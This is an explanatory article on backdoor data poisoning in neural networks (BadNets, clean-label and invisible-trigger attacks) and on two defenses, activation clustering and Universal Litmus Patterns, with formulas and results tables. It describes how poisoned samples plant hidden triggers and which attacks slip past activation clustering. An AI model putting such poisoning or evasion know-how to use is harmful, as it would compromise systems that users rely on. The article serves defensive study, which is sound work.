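# Activation Clustering and Universal Litmus Patterns: Detecting Poisoned Training Data and Backdoored Neural Networks

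## Backdoors in neural networks and what a defender can inspect

A backdoor is a hidden rule that makes a neural network produce an output chosen by an attacker whenever a particular feature, called the trigger, appears in the input. The trigger may be a sticker on a road sign, a bright pixel in the corner of an image or an odd word at the end of a film review. On inputs without the trigger, the network behaves normally. Researchers call such a network a backdoored model or, in some papers, a trojaned network.

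*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) proposed activation clustering, an early detection method that searches a training set for the examples that planted a backdoor. *Universal Litmus Patterns* (Kolouri, Saha and colleagues, 2019) introduced another early method, which uses optimised test images called Universal Litmus Patterns (ULPs). A defender feeds these images to a trained image classifier to find out whether it contains a backdoor. Both papers illustrate the danger with a stop sign that a classifier labels as a speed limit sign.

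### The BadNets attack

The case comes from *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), which the US standards agency NIST (2025) lists as the first backdoor poisoning attack. The New York University researchers used 8,612 images of American roads, with signs classed as stop, speed limit or warning. They copied some of the images and pasted a yellow square, about the size of a Post-it note, onto the lower part of the sign in each copy. Then they changed the label of the altered stop signs to "speed limit" and trained a network on both the original and altered images.

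Each altered image is a poisoned sample, a training example that the attacker has added or changed to plant the backdoor. Its source class is its true class (stop sign), and its target class is the one the attacker wants the network to output (speed limit). Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the loss, which measures how far the predictions are from the labels. Thousands of ordinary images pair a red octagon with the label "stop", while the poisoned ones pair an octagon and a yellow square with "speed limit". Training tends to find weights that fit both groups by treating the square as overriding evidence for "speed limit".

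The finished network labelled 90.3% of the stop signs with a yellow square as speed limit signs. Stickers of a bomb and a flower worked on 94.2% and 93.7%, respectively. Gu and colleagues also stuck a Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network classified the photograph as a speed limit sign with 95% confidence. Retraining did not remove a related backdoor, which made a network assign signs with the trigger to a random wrong class. After the researchers retrained that network's final layers on clean Swedish signs, it classified 74.9% of ordinary images correctly, but only 61.6% of images with the trigger.

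The usual measure of such an attack is the attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs that the network assigns to the target class. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, write it as

$$\Pr_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[f(T(x)) = t \mid y \neq t\right],$$

where $x$ is a test image drawn from the data distribution $\mathcal{D}$, $y$ its true class, $T$ the function that adds the trigger, $f$ the trained network and $t$ the target class. The condition $y \neq t$ leaves out images that belong to the target class anyway. If an attack has a single source class, only images of that class count: 903 misread signs out of 1,000 stop signs with stickers would give a rate of 90.3%. Other attacks have no particular source class. Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*, define a backdoor as one whose trigger sends an input of any class to the target.

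### Why a test on clean data does not reveal it

A buyer normally accepts a network if its accuracy on held-out images is high enough. The attacker in *BadNets* designs the backdoor to pass this check. The held-out images contain no triggers, so they don't activate the hidden rule. The yellow-square network averaged 89.3% accuracy on clean signs, against 90.0% for a network trained without a backdoor.

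That average conceals a drop in accuracy on clean speed limit signs, from 88.3% to 82.9% with the yellow square and to 76.3% with the bomb. A user who knew how accurate a clean network is in each class might have become suspicious, but one who had only a target for overall accuracy would not. In a simpler experiment on handwritten digits, Gu and colleagues used a single bright pixel as the trigger and tried all 90 pairs of source and target digits. The error on clean digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and in some cases it fell slightly.

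A test set containing the trigger would expose the backdoor, but only the attacker knows what the trigger is. Wang and colleagues point out that it can take any shape, including a small patch in a corner. This freedom also distinguishes backdoors from adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker alters slightly so that an honestly trained network misclassifies them. To make an adversarial example, the attacker has to compute a change that exploits the network as it is, usually a new one for each image, whereas a backdoor attacker picks a convenient trigger in advance and trains the network to respond to it.

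### Activations and logits in a convolutional network

The networks in these experiments are convolutional networks, for years the standard design for image classifiers. A convolutional layer holds a set of filters, each a small grid of weights. The layer slides each filter across the image, multiplies the weights by the pixel values beneath them and writes the sum into a new grid. The new grid shows where the filter's pattern occurs in the image. Pooling layers shrink these grids, for instance by averaging neighbouring values. The next convolutional layer applies its own filters to the previous layer's grids, so later layers combine the edges and patches of colour found in earlier ones into more complex shapes. The final layers are fully connected, meaning that each unit uses all the numbers from the previous layer, and the last of them produces one score per class.

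The digit classifier in *BadNets* is small enough to trace layer by layer. The first convolutional layer applies 16 filters to an image of 28 by 28 pixels, producing 16 grids of 24 by 24 numbers, which pooling reduces to 12 by 12. A second convolutional layer turns these into 32 grids of 8 by 8, which pooling reduces to 4 by 4. The resulting 512 numbers enter a fully connected layer of 512 units, from which the network computes ten outputs, one for each digit.

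The numbers that a layer computes for a given input are its activations. With $a_{i-1}$ for the activations of the previous layer, those of layer $i$ are

$$a_i = \phi(w_i a_{i-1} + b_i),$$

where training sets the weights $w_i$ and the offsets $b_i$, and $\phi$ is a simple non-linear function, often one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The last hidden layer is the final one before the output. In the digit classifier its activations are a list of 512 numbers, the network's most condensed description of the image. One more weighted sum turns this list into the logits, the raw scores for the classes. The softmax function then converts logits into probabilities by raising $e$ to the power of each and dividing by the total. Logits of 4, 2 and 1, for example, become about 84%, 11% and 4%.

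An attacker who leaves the network's design unchanged can hide a backdoor only in the weights, so the backdoor has to work through the values the network normally computes. Gu and colleagues found that some first-layer filters in the digit classifier responded specifically to the trigger. In a traffic-sign network they found no such filters, but three groups of units in the last convolutional layer became active only when the trigger, a sticker, was in the image. They knew the trigger and could compare images with and without it. A defender has to find traces of a backdoor without that knowledge. Activation clustering uses the last hidden layer's activations on the training data, and the ULP method uses the logits.

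### False labels and clean labels

Anyone can see that a stop sign labelled "speed limit" is mislabelled. The same is true of a tweet full of hate speech labelled "no hate speech", an example from *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (Kirci and Gursoy, 2025). The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) calls such false labels "dirty". An earlier survey, *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020), notes that this kind of poisoning also requires an attacker who can influence the labelling. Attackers often lack that influence. In malware detection, an example from NIST, they can submit files to a shared database, but antivirus software or some other outside process assigns the labels.

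In a clean-label attack, every poisoned sample has a label that looks right. Turner and colleagues had little success with the obvious method, which is to put the trigger only on images that already belong to the target class, for example a small corner pattern on photographs of birds labelled "bird". Even with 25% poisoning, the attack success rate exceeded 50% for only one class. A network can recognise these birds by their beaks and feathers, so it can learn the label without relying on the pattern.

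They therefore made the birds harder to recognise before adding the trigger. One method uses a generative network, which turns lists of numbers into images. They found the lists that reproduce a bird and an image of another class, then generated an image from a point between the two, close enough to the bird for the label to remain plausible. The other method changes the pixels within a small limit to maximise the loss of a separately trained classifier. Both methods make the natural features less reliable during training, so the trigger becomes the easier cue and the attack works. The Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attack, described in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, instead alters images of the target class so that a network's internal representation of them is close to that of images with the trigger.

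NIST says that clean-label attacks typically need more poisoned samples than attacks with false labels. *Narcissus* (2022) describes an exception, an attack that needed to poison only 0.05% of the training set, or 25 images in a set of 50,000. The attacker needs to know only representative examples of the target class.

The difference matters especially for activation clustering. A poisoned stop sign among speed limit signs differs from them in both its sticker and its sign type, whereas a poisoned bird among birds mostly lacks the second kind of difference. Poison with false labels is therefore often the easiest kind to detect for filters that use a network's internal representations, according to *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*.

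### Two defenders with different material

Chen and colleagues consider an organisation that collects data from sources it cannot fully trust and trains the network itself. The attacker might be a crowd worker, a data curator or someone who has broken into a data source, and can alter some samples and their labels but does not take part in training. The defender does not know which samples are bad or what the trigger is, but has the whole training set and can record the trained network's activations for each sample.

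Kolouri and colleagues consider a user who has either paid an outside company to train a network or downloaded a finished one. An attacker may also swap a downloaded file on the way. In the journal version of *BadNets*, Gu, Liu and colleagues identified weaknesses in two popular online collections of trained networks that would have allowed such a substitution. The user usually doesn't have the training data, but can feed inputs to the network and look at its outputs. The defender in *Neural Cleanse* has the finished network and also a set of correctly labelled samples.

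Activation clustering identifies suspect training samples, which the defender can remove or relabel before training again. ULPs classify the network as a whole, and a user without training data may have no better response to a backdoored network than to reject it. Neither result can replace the other. Clean training data does not guarantee a clean network, because a malicious trainer can set the weights by hand, as the *BadNets* threat model allows. Even when ULPs correctly flag a network as backdoored, they do not identify the samples responsible. An organisation that trains its own network could in principle use both methods, but someone who has only the network cannot use activation clustering.

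Each method also depends on an assumption about what backdoors look like. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) argues that this is unavoidable because finding poisoned samples is an ill-defined task without some assumption about the data or the attack. The data alone does not distinguish a planted link between a yellow square and a class from a natural link between another feature and that class. Activation clustering relies on latent separability, the assumption that poisoned and clean samples with the same label form distinct groups in the network's activations. ULPs rely on a model population, a collection of networks already labelled clean or backdoored, and on the assumption that the network under test resembles them.

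### Measures of success

*Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2022) uses two rates to evaluate methods that filter training data. The elimination rate is the share of poisoned samples that the filter removes, and the sacrifice rate is the share of clean samples that it removes by mistake. For example, if a training set of 50,000 images contains 150 poisoned ones, and a filter removes 120 of these along with 997 of the 49,850 clean images, the elimination rate is 80% and the sacrifice rate is 2%. Yet nearly nine in ten of the removed images are clean, because the training set contains far more clean images than poisoned ones.

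Even after a defense eliminates 80% of the poisoned samples, the remaining 30 may be enough to plant the backdoor again. Qi and colleagues therefore retrain the network on the filtered data and report the attack success rate and the network's accuracy on clean images.

For a detector that tests whole networks, the true-positive rate is the share of backdoored networks it flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of clean networks it flags. If it flags 90 of 100 backdoored networks and 5 of 100 clean ones, the rates are 90% and 5%. Test collections often contain equal numbers of both kinds, which makes a detector's alarms look more reliable than they would be in use. In a repository of 10,000 networks, 100 of them backdoored, the same detector would flag 90 backdoored networks and 495 clean ones, so only about 15% of its alarms would be correct.

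Most detectors give each network a score and flag it if the score exceeds a threshold chosen by the user. Lowering the threshold catches more backdoored models but also flags more clean ones. The AUC (area under the curve) summarizes performance over all thresholds. The curve plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate, and the area under it equals the probability that a random backdoored model scores higher than a random clean one. For example, if three backdoored models score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 and two clean models score 0.6 and 0.2, the backdoored model scores higher in five of the six backdoored-clean pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 on average and a perfect ranking gives 1. Because the AUC includes thresholds that would flag most clean models, two detectors with the same AUC can differ considerably at the low false-positive rates that a user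 of a large repository would need.

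## Activation clustering: finding poisoned samples in a training set

A network trained on the poisoned road signs outputs "speed limit" for both real speed limit signs and stop signs with a sticker. It recognises the former by the features of a speed limit sign, but for the latter it responds to the features of a stop sign together with the sticker. Chen and colleagues expected this difference to appear in the activations of the last hidden layer. When they plotted these activations in three dimensions, the samples of a poisoned class formed two distinct groups, while those of an unpoisoned class did not.

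"Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering" explains the gap by what the network has to learn. A backdoored model must still distinguish ordinary stop signs from ordinary speed limit signs. A poisoned stop sign looks mostly like a stop sign, so its activations should lie near those of clean stop signs and away from those of speed limit signs. Natural variety within a class does not have the same effect, because nothing in training forces the network to distinguish a sign reading 25 from one reading 45 if both are labeled "speed limit".

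Chen and colleagues present activation clustering as the first way to find backdoor-poisoned samples without any verified clean data. Some earlier defenses for digit classifiers assumed a trusted set of 10,000 to 60,000 images. Others looked for training samples that hurt the network's performance, which does not work for a backdoor because the defender has no test inputs with the trigger.

### From training samples to groups of activations

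The defender first trains a network on the whole untrusted dataset, including any poison. The network has to learn the backdoor, because the method relies on the backdoor's effect on the activations. The defender then runs every training sample through it and records each sample's activations in the last hidden layer as a single list of numbers. Chen and colleagues tried including other layers on handwritten digits, but detection was better with the last hidden layer alone. They explain that early layers respond to simple features such as edges, which carry little information about poison and may only add noise.

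Next, the defender groups the recorded activations by class. Chen and colleagues are inconsistent about whether this means the sample's training label, as in their main text, or the class the trained network predicts, as in their pseudocode. The two groupings are the same if the network predicts the training label for every training sample, which is nearly true when it fits its training data closely and has learned the backdoor.

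Grouping by label and grouping by prediction give different results wherever the network disagrees with a label. Suppose a poisoned stop sign is labeled as a speed limit sign, but the network still classifies it as a stop sign. Grouping by label puts the image in the speed limit group with the other poisoned images, while grouping by prediction puts it among the real stop signs, where it is much harder to notice. IBM's patent application *Detecting Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2020) uses the predicted class, while the later patent *Automatically determining whether an activation cluster contains poisonous data* (2022) uses the training label.

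### Ten components and two clusters

If a class has 6,000 images and the last hidden layer has 512 units, the activations form a table of 6,000 rows and 512 columns. Clustering these rows directly works poorly because small irrelevant differences add up across the many dimensions, until a point is not much closer to its near neighbours than to remote points. Chen and colleagues therefore use independent component analysis (ICA) to reduce each row to ten numbers before clustering.

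ICA treats each row of measurements $x$ as a mixture of hidden signals $s$,

$$x = As,$$

where the matrix $A$ describes the mixing. The method estimates a matrix $W$ for which the components of $Wx$ are as statistically independent of each other as possible. The textbook example is a room with several speakers and several microphones. Each microphone records a blend of all the voices, and ICA recovers the separate voices from the blends. It relies on the fact that a sum of independent signals tends to follow a bell curve more closely than the signals themselves do, so it searches for directions in which the data look least like a bell curve. A class made up of a large clean group and a smaller poisoned group has two humps along the direction that separates them. That is far from a bell curve, and ICA has a good chance of picking it out.

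Chen and colleagues found independent component analysis (ICA) more effective than the more familiar principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions in which the data vary most. They do not name the ICA algorithm they used, but a common one, FastICA, usually starts with PCA, rescales the resulting components to equal spread and then rotates them. Rotation does not change the distances between points, so any advantage for a clustering method that uses only distances must come from the rescaling. Rescaling gives a direction in which poisoned samples differ only modestly from clean ones as much weight as a direction with large natural variation. Using six, ten or fourteen components gave roughly equal results.

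The defender then splits each class in two with k-means, setting $k$, the number of clusters, to 2. The algorithm looks for the split that minimises

$$\sum_{j=1}^{2}\;\sum_{z_i \in C_j} \lVert z_i - \mu_j \rVert^2,$$

where $z_i$ is the list of ten numbers for sample $i$, $C_j$ is a cluster and $\mu_j$ is the mean of its members. It starts with two provisional centres, assigns every point to the nearer one, moves each centre to the mean of its points and repeats these steps until nothing changes. Take the values 1, 2, 9 and 10 on a line, with starting centres at 1 and 2. In the first round only the value 1 belongs to the left centre, and the right centre moves to 7, the mean of 2, 9 and 10. The value 2 is now closer to the left centre, so it changes sides. The centres move to 1.5 and 9.5, and the algorithm stops.

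Chen and colleagues compared k-means with three other clustering methods (DBSCAN, Gaussian mixture models and affinity propagation) and judged it the best in speed and accuracy. But k-means always splits a class into two clusters, even when none of its samples are poisoned, so the defender needs a further test to decide whether either cluster is suspicious.

### Three ways to judge a cluster

*Exclusionary reclassification* uses a second network. The defender removes a cluster from the training set, trains a new network on the rest and lets it classify the removed samples. If the samples are clean, the new network should mostly agree with their labels, because it has learned the class from the remaining examples. If they are poisoned, it has never seen these triggered images with the false label and should mostly assign them to their source class. The score is

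$$\text{ExRe} = \frac{l}{p},$$

where $l$ is the number of removed samples that the new network classifies as their label and $p$ is the number that it assigns to the most common other class. Chen and colleagues suggest a threshold of 1. A lower score means that the cluster is poisoned, and the most common other class is then the likely source.

In one experiment by Chen and colleagues, the class of handwritten zeros contained nines with a trigger. The new network classified 1% of the removed cluster as zeros and 90% as nines, so the score was 1/90, or about 0.01. The same class without poison scored 15.18.

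If the defender removes the large clean cluster, the only remaining examples labelled "zero" are nines with a trigger. The new network then has no ordinary zeros to learn from and will probably assign the removed ones to other digits, which makes clean data look poisoned. The test is therefore safest on the smaller cluster, assuming most of each class is clean. It also requires a full training run for each cluster or set of clusters that the defender wants to check.

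*Relative size* requires no retraining. In the experiments, k-means put poisoned and clean samples in different clusters over 99% of the time. So if 15% of a class is poisoned, one cluster should hold about 15% of the samples, whereas a clean class tends to split more evenly. A defender who believes an attacker can poison at most $p\%$ of a class marks any cluster below that size as poisoned. In the workshop version of the paper, Chen and colleagues also mark a cluster of exactly $p\%$, which makes more sense if the attacker poisons the full $p\%$.

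The *silhouette score* measures how well two clusters describe a class. For each sample $i$, let $a(i)$ be its average distance to the other members of its own cluster and $b(i)$ its average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster, which here is the only other one. The sample's silhouette is

$$s(i) = \frac{b(i) - a(i)}{\max\{a(i),\, b(i)\}},$$

and the score for the class is the mean over all samples. It ranges from −1 to 1. A sample with an average distance of 4 to its own cluster and 5 to the other has a silhouette of 0.2. A high score indicates that the class really consists of two groups, and the defender treats the smaller one as poisoned. Chen and colleagues recommend calibrating the threshold on trusted data if any is available. If not, they consider a value between 0.10 and 0.15 reasonable.

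All three tests can run automatically, but a person may want to look at a suspicious cluster before deleting it. For images, Chen and colleagues arrange thumbnails of the cluster's images in a mosaic or average the images into one. The mosaic for one cluster labelled "speed limit" shows stop signs with a yellow note. For text, they list the words that characterise each cluster.

### Results on digits, road signs and film reviews

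The main experiments used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and a small network with two convolutional and two fully connected layers. Chen and colleagues added a pattern of inverted pixels to the bottom right corner of some digits and labelled them as the next digit up, so that a triggered 3 became a "4" and a triggered 9 became a "0". At 10% poisoning, the rate they report in detail, activation clustering correctly sorted 99.97% of the samples into poisoned and clean, and at least 99.89% for every digit.

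To test whether the network's activations were necessary, they also clustered the images' raw pixels with the same ICA and k-means. With 10% of the samples poisoned, this was only 58.6% accurate, whereas labeling every sample clean would be 90% accurate. The F1 score, which combines the share of flagged samples that are poisoned with the share of poisoned samples that are flagged, was 15.8%, compared with about 17% for flagging samples by coin toss. With 33% poisoned, clustering the pixels did much better, reaching 90.8% accuracy and an F1 score of 86.4%, so using activations makes more difference when fewer samples are poisoned.

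In the headline result, the accuracy and F1 score for the digit zero are inconsistent if a tenth of the class was poisoned. The accuracy of 99.89% means that 0.11% of the samples were misclassified, which would limit the F1 score to about 99.5%. Chen and colleagues report 99.83%, which matches a class that is one-third poisoned, so some of the figures may come from their run with 33% poisoning. They describe the results at 10%, 15% and 33% as nearly identical, so the conclusion probably stands, but the second decimal place deserves little weight.

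For road signs, they cropped signs from the LISA dataset's video frames, which were recorded from a moving car. They scaled the images to 32 by 32 pixels and sorted them into five classes: restriction, speed limit, stop, warning and yield. As in *BadNets*, the poisoned samples were stop signs with a Post-it note on them, labeled as speed limit signs. At 15% and 33% poisoning, the clustering separated poisoned and clean samples without error.

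They could not plant this backdoor with 10% or less of the target class poisoned. Low poisoning rates on road signs therefore remained untested, and the perfect score applies only to attacks that poisoned more than 10% of the class. This limit is specific to their setup, since the attack in *Narcissus* succeeds at a 0.05% poisoning rate.

The text experiment, which Chen and colleagues call an initial exploration, used film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes. The classifier was a convolutional network whose filters slide over sequences of words. Chen and colleagues poisoned the training set by adding the signature "-travelerthehorse" to the end of some positive reviews and labelling them negative. The trained network then classified positive reviews as negative whenever the signature was present. Activation clustering again separated the negative class without error, with 4,798 legitimate reviews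 in one cluster and 479 poisoned reviews in the other. The poisoned reviews make up about 9% of the class, the smallest share for which Chen and colleagues report cluster sizes.

A topic model, which finds groups of words that often occur together, made the difference between the clusters easy to see. Typical words in the large cluster were "bad", "dull" and "enough". In the small one, the signature ranked first in both topics, followed by words such as "good" and "fun", which are odd in a collection of negative reviews. A defender who read on would find entries such as "Best indie of the year, so far", followed by the signature. But this was a favourable case, because the trigger was an invented word that appeared in every poisoned review and nowhere else.

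### Mixed classes and several sources of poison

A class can contain several natural groups, and k-means might separate those groups instead of separating poisoned samples from clean ones. To test this, Chen and colleagues merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class, called "7+", and added sixes carrying the backdoor trigger. The clustering still separated poisoned from clean samples with 99.93% accuracy. The three digits look different from each other, but the network had to give them the same label, so training did not require it to represent them differently.

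Activation clustering also worked when the poison came from several classes. In one test, triggered fours, fives and sixes all had the label "7+". A split into two clusters could in principle have divided the poisoned samples, but accuracy was 99.9%. A plot of the activations showed the poisoned samples close together and near the clean fours, fives and sixes, as the explanation in terms of source classes predicts. In a similar test on road signs, Chen and colleagues put triggered stop signs and speed limit signs into the warning class, which includes everything from pedestrian crossings to road dips, and the clustering made no errors.

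These tests leave out some ordinary situations. The network can ignore the variety created by merging three digits, but a natural class may contain a small subgroup that the network processes differently, such as photographs taken at night. K-means would not distinguish such a subgroup from poison. Exclusionary reclassification could help if the new network recognises the subgroup without having trained on it.

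### How reliable are the three tests?

After separating the samples, a defender still has to work out which classes contain poison. Chen and colleagues applied the three tests to ten classes, each with and without poison. The attacker had poisoned 15% of most classes, but 30% of the warning signs, because the network needed more examples to learn two backdoors at once. The table gives the share of samples in the smaller cluster and the two scores.

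| Class | Smaller cluster, poisoned | Smaller cluster, clean | ExRe, poisoned | ExRe, clean | Silhouette, poisoned | Silhouette, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit 0 | 15% | 47% | 0.01 | 15.18 | 0.21 | 0.08 |
| Digit 1 | 15% | 42% | 0 | 8.92 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| Digit 2 | 15% | 43% | 0.01 | 8.35 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Digit 3 | 15% | 44% | 0.01 | 6.49 | 0.21 | 0.08 |
| Digit 4 | 15% | 30% | 0 | 15.47 | 0.22 | 0.09 |
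| Digit 5 | 15% | 37% | 0 | 9.40 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Digits 7+ | 15% | 30% | 0.01 | 23.74 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Speed limit signs | 15% | 37% | 0.13 | 3.54 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Warning signs | 29% | 45% | 0 | 5.83 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Negative reviews | 9% | 44% | 0.01 | 315.5 | 0.30 | 0.07 |

Exclusionary reclassification identified every class correctly. Poisoned clusters scored at most 0.13 and clean ones at least 3.54, with the threshold set at 1. Chen and colleagues recommend this test as the best automatic one and used it in their main experiments.

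Several printed scores do not match the percentages beside them. For the clean zeros, the new network classified 96% of the removed samples as their label, so at most 4% went to any other class and the score should be at least 24. The printed score is 15.18. Recalculating the scores from the percentages leaves every cluster on the same side of the threshold, so the verdicts do not change.

The poisoned speed limit signs show a weakness in the method's secondary use, identifying the source class. The new network classified only 45% of the removed stop signs as "stop" and none as "speed limit", so the other 55% must have been classified as restriction, warning or yield. This was enough to show that the cluster was poisoned, but a defender could not have relied on the new network to relabel each image correctly.

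Relative size works well in the table if the defender knows roughly how much poison to expect. With a limit of 20%, the test catches the nine classes with 15% poison or less and raises no false alarms, but it misses the warning-sign class. A 30% limit catches that class too, but if clusters of exactly 30% count, it also flags the clean digit 4 and the clean 7+ class, which split 30 to 70 without any poison. A limit that high is plausible, since Chen and colleagues ran attacks with 33% poisoning.

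The silhouette score was the least dependable. A threshold of 0.15 caught seven of the ten poisoned classes with no false alarms. A threshold of 0.10 caught nine but also flagged three clean classes, each with a score of 0.11. A threshold of 0.12 would have caught eight with no false alarms, but choosing it would have required already knowing which classes were poisoned. Chen and colleagues write that the score was consistently higher for a poisoned class than for the same class without poison, but in their own results the warning signs scored 0.09 both times.

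The clustering had separated those warning signs perfectly, so the problem was the score. One likely reason is the use of ten components. If they all have equal spread and the poison differs from the clean samples in only one or two of them, the others add much the same distance to every pair of points. The average distances $a(i)$ and $b(i)$ are then close even when the groups do not overlap. Chen and colleagues also tried the gap statistic, another standard way to decide between one cluster and two, with little success.

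### Repairing the network

Once the defender has found the poisoned samples, the simplest remedy is to delete them and train a new network. Chen and colleagues propose a faster method, in which the defender relabels each poisoned sample with its source class and continues training the existing network on these samples alone. For example, an image of a nine that contains the trigger and was labeled "zero" is now labeled "nine", which teaches the network to ignore the trigger.

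On MNIST, retraining the model on only the relabelled samples took 14 epochs (passes through the training samples), compared with 80 for training from scratch on the full dataset. Each of the 14 epochs also covered fewer samples, so retraining reduced computation by more than the difference in epochs.

Chen and colleagues tested the repair on a network trained with 33% poisoning, using a mixture of clean and triggered digits. Before the repair, the network misclassified 31% to 35% of the images in each class, about what you would expect if the backdoor worked on nearly all of the triggered third. Afterwards, it misclassified 0% to 1.6%. The mixture included clean digits, so the low error also shows that training on triggered images alone had not damaged the network's accuracy on clean ones.

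How well the repair works depends on how accurately the poisoned samples are relabelled. On MNIST, the retrained network in the ExRe test classified at least 90% of the poisoned digits as their source class, so the defender could relabel the whole cluster as that class. A person would have had to look at the speed limit signs before relabelling them. Poison from several sources takes more work still, because the fours, fives and sixes in the 7+ class each need a different label.

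### What the method takes for granted

The defender must have the complete training set and be able to train a network on it. Exclusionary reclassification also assumes that the rest of the class is large and varied enough to train a second network to recognize the class.

Poisoned samples must be a minority of their class, because the defender treats the smaller cluster as suspicious. If they are too few, however, k-means may split the class along some larger natural division instead. Chen and colleagues report no experiment in which poison made up much less than a tenth of its class.

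The network that the defender examines must also have learned the backdoor. If it has not, the poisoned samples may not stand out in the expected way, yet a network of a different design trained later on the same data could still learn the backdoor. A clean result strictly applies to the dataset and network together, and the defender can extend it to the dataset alone only with some caution.

The method depends on latent separability, the assumption that poisoned and clean samples produce distinguishable activations. The experiments tested this assumption only in an easy case, because every poisoned sample had a false label. Exclusionary reclassification can also fail on clean-label attacks. If a poisoned image of a bird is correctly labeled as a bird, the new network should classify it as a bird, and the method counts that match as evidence that the cluster is clean.

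Chen and colleagues considered whether an attacker could keep poisoned and clean samples from separating into different clusters. The attacker would need poisoned samples whose activations resemble those of the target class, and would have to make them without knowing the design or training settings of the defender's network. Small pixel changes could achieve this in one network, but Chen and colleagues saw no guarantee that the resulting backdoor would work on new images. If the attacker also had to add such changes when using the backdoor, it would lose the convenience of a simple trigger. They found no obvious way around the defense, but they did not build an attack to test it and called for further work. Later attacks did evade the defense.

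### The method in current software

IBM included activation clustering in version 0.3.0 of its open-source Adversarial Robustness Toolbox and presented the release at the Black Hat USA security conference. IBM Research's *The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v0.3.0* describes good results on known backdoor attacks but warns that attackers who know about a defense can bypass it efficiently. The toolbox has since moved to LF AI & Data, a foundation for open-source AI projects, whose *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox Home* lists it as a "Graduate" project.

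As of May 2026, the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox still includes the method as `ActivationDefence`, in the module *art.defences.detector.poison*. The documentation lists k-means as the only clustering algorithm, but users can choose the number of clusters. They can reduce the activations' dimensionality with PCA, FastICA or t-SNE, which places similar points close together on a low-dimensional map. IBM's patent application uses PCA for digits and ICA or t-SNE for road signs, although the paper favours ICA.

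The documentation lists two options for judging clusters, "smaller" and "distance". The "smaller" option marks the cluster with fewer samples as poisoned, which makes sense only for a class the defender already suspects. In the ten clean classes of the table above, the smaller cluster held 40% of the samples on average, so a defender who deleted it from every class would lose a large part of the clean data.

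The "distance" option uses the distance between clusters. *Automatically determining whether an activation cluster contains poisonous data* describes a test of this kind. It computes the median activations of each cluster and each whole class, then marks a cluster as poisoned if its median is at least as close to another class's median as to its own class's median. The median of a class stays near its clean majority, so poisoned stop signs labeled "speed limit" should be closer to the median of the stop sign class. The test avoids retraining and also suggests which class the poisoned samples came from.

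The toolbox offers exclusionary reclassification as a second step for suspicious clusters. If a cluster still looks poisoned, the software records the likely source class and relabels the samples. Separate functions then continue training the network on the corrected labels. By default, they stop when the backdoor success rate is at most 1% or after 50 epochs, whichever comes first. One of them sets aside 30% of the corrected samples to test whether the backdoor is gone.

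Other libraries made different choices. *training filtering*, a page in the TrojanZoo documentation, describes a version that by default uses FastICA with ten components and the silhouette score, which is close to the original paper. The version in BackdoorBench, a benchmark of attacks and defenses, uses PCA. Both offer several tests for judging the clusters. Two evaluations of "activation clustering" may therefore have run noticeably different procedures, so a comparison between them needs to state at least how each one reduced the activations and which cluster test it used.

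## Activation clustering with few poisoned samples and less obvious triggers

Chen and colleagues tested activation clustering only on attacks that poisoned roughly a tenth of a class or more, with a trigger that looked much the same in every poisoned sample. Qi and colleagues tested it on six attacks that each used only 150 poisoned images. Some of the attacks used triggers that are hard or impossible to see. The dataset was CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten equal classes, so the poison made up 0.3% of the training set and about 3% of the target class.

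The network was ResNet-20, a 20-layer convolutional network, and each result is an average over three runs. Random flips and crops of the training images can change how well a defense works, so Qi and colleagues trained networks with and without them and reported the better result. Their version of activation clustering removes a cluster if it holds less than 35% of its class. The last column of the table gives results for SPECTRE, a later detector (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021).

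| Attack | Poison removed by activation clustering | Clean images lost | Attack success before | Attack success after removal and retraining | Poison removed by SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets: a small patch | 100% | 7.1% | 99.9% | 1.1% | 100% |
| Blended: a faint second picture over the whole image | 0% | 0% | 89.0% | 87.8% | 96.4% |
| ISSBA: an invisible pattern that differs from image to image | 0% | 0% | 95.3% | 95.3% | 100% |
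| Input-dependent: a pattern generated to suit each image | 30.6% | 5.3% | 97.5% | 69.7% | 99.8% |
| Clean-label: a trigger on correctly labelled images | 33.3% | 1.0% | 93.6% | 62.2% | 100% |
| Source-specific: a patch that works only on chosen source classes | 33.1% | 5.4% | 96.5% | 65.2% | 100% |

Activation clustering removed all the poison only in the BadNets attack, the one most like its original tests. Even there, it removed about 3,500 clean images. A cluster with less than 35% of a class of about 5,000 images contains fewer than 1,800, so the method must have removed clusters from classes with no poison.

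Activation clustering removed no images, poisoned or clean, against the blended and ISSBA attacks, so it flagged no class. If k-means had put the 150 poisoned images in their own cluster, that cluster would have held about 3% of the class, and the 35% rule would have removed it. K-means must instead have split the target class into two large clusters, mostly along some natural division among the clean images.

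The three results near 33% probably mean that the method found nearly all the poisoned samples in one run and none in the other two. The attack success rates fit this reading. For the clean-label attack, two runs at 93.6% and one near zero would average about 62%, and the reported figure is 62.2%. A defender trains the network once, so they would get one of these outcomes without knowing which.

SPECTRE removed 96% to 100% of the poisoned samples in all six attacks and only 0.2% of the clean images. The poisoned samples were therefore separable in the network's activations, but activation clustering missed them. The comparison is uneven, though, because Qi and colleagues gave SPECTRE the expected number of poisoned samples, and a defender without that number might not have done as well.

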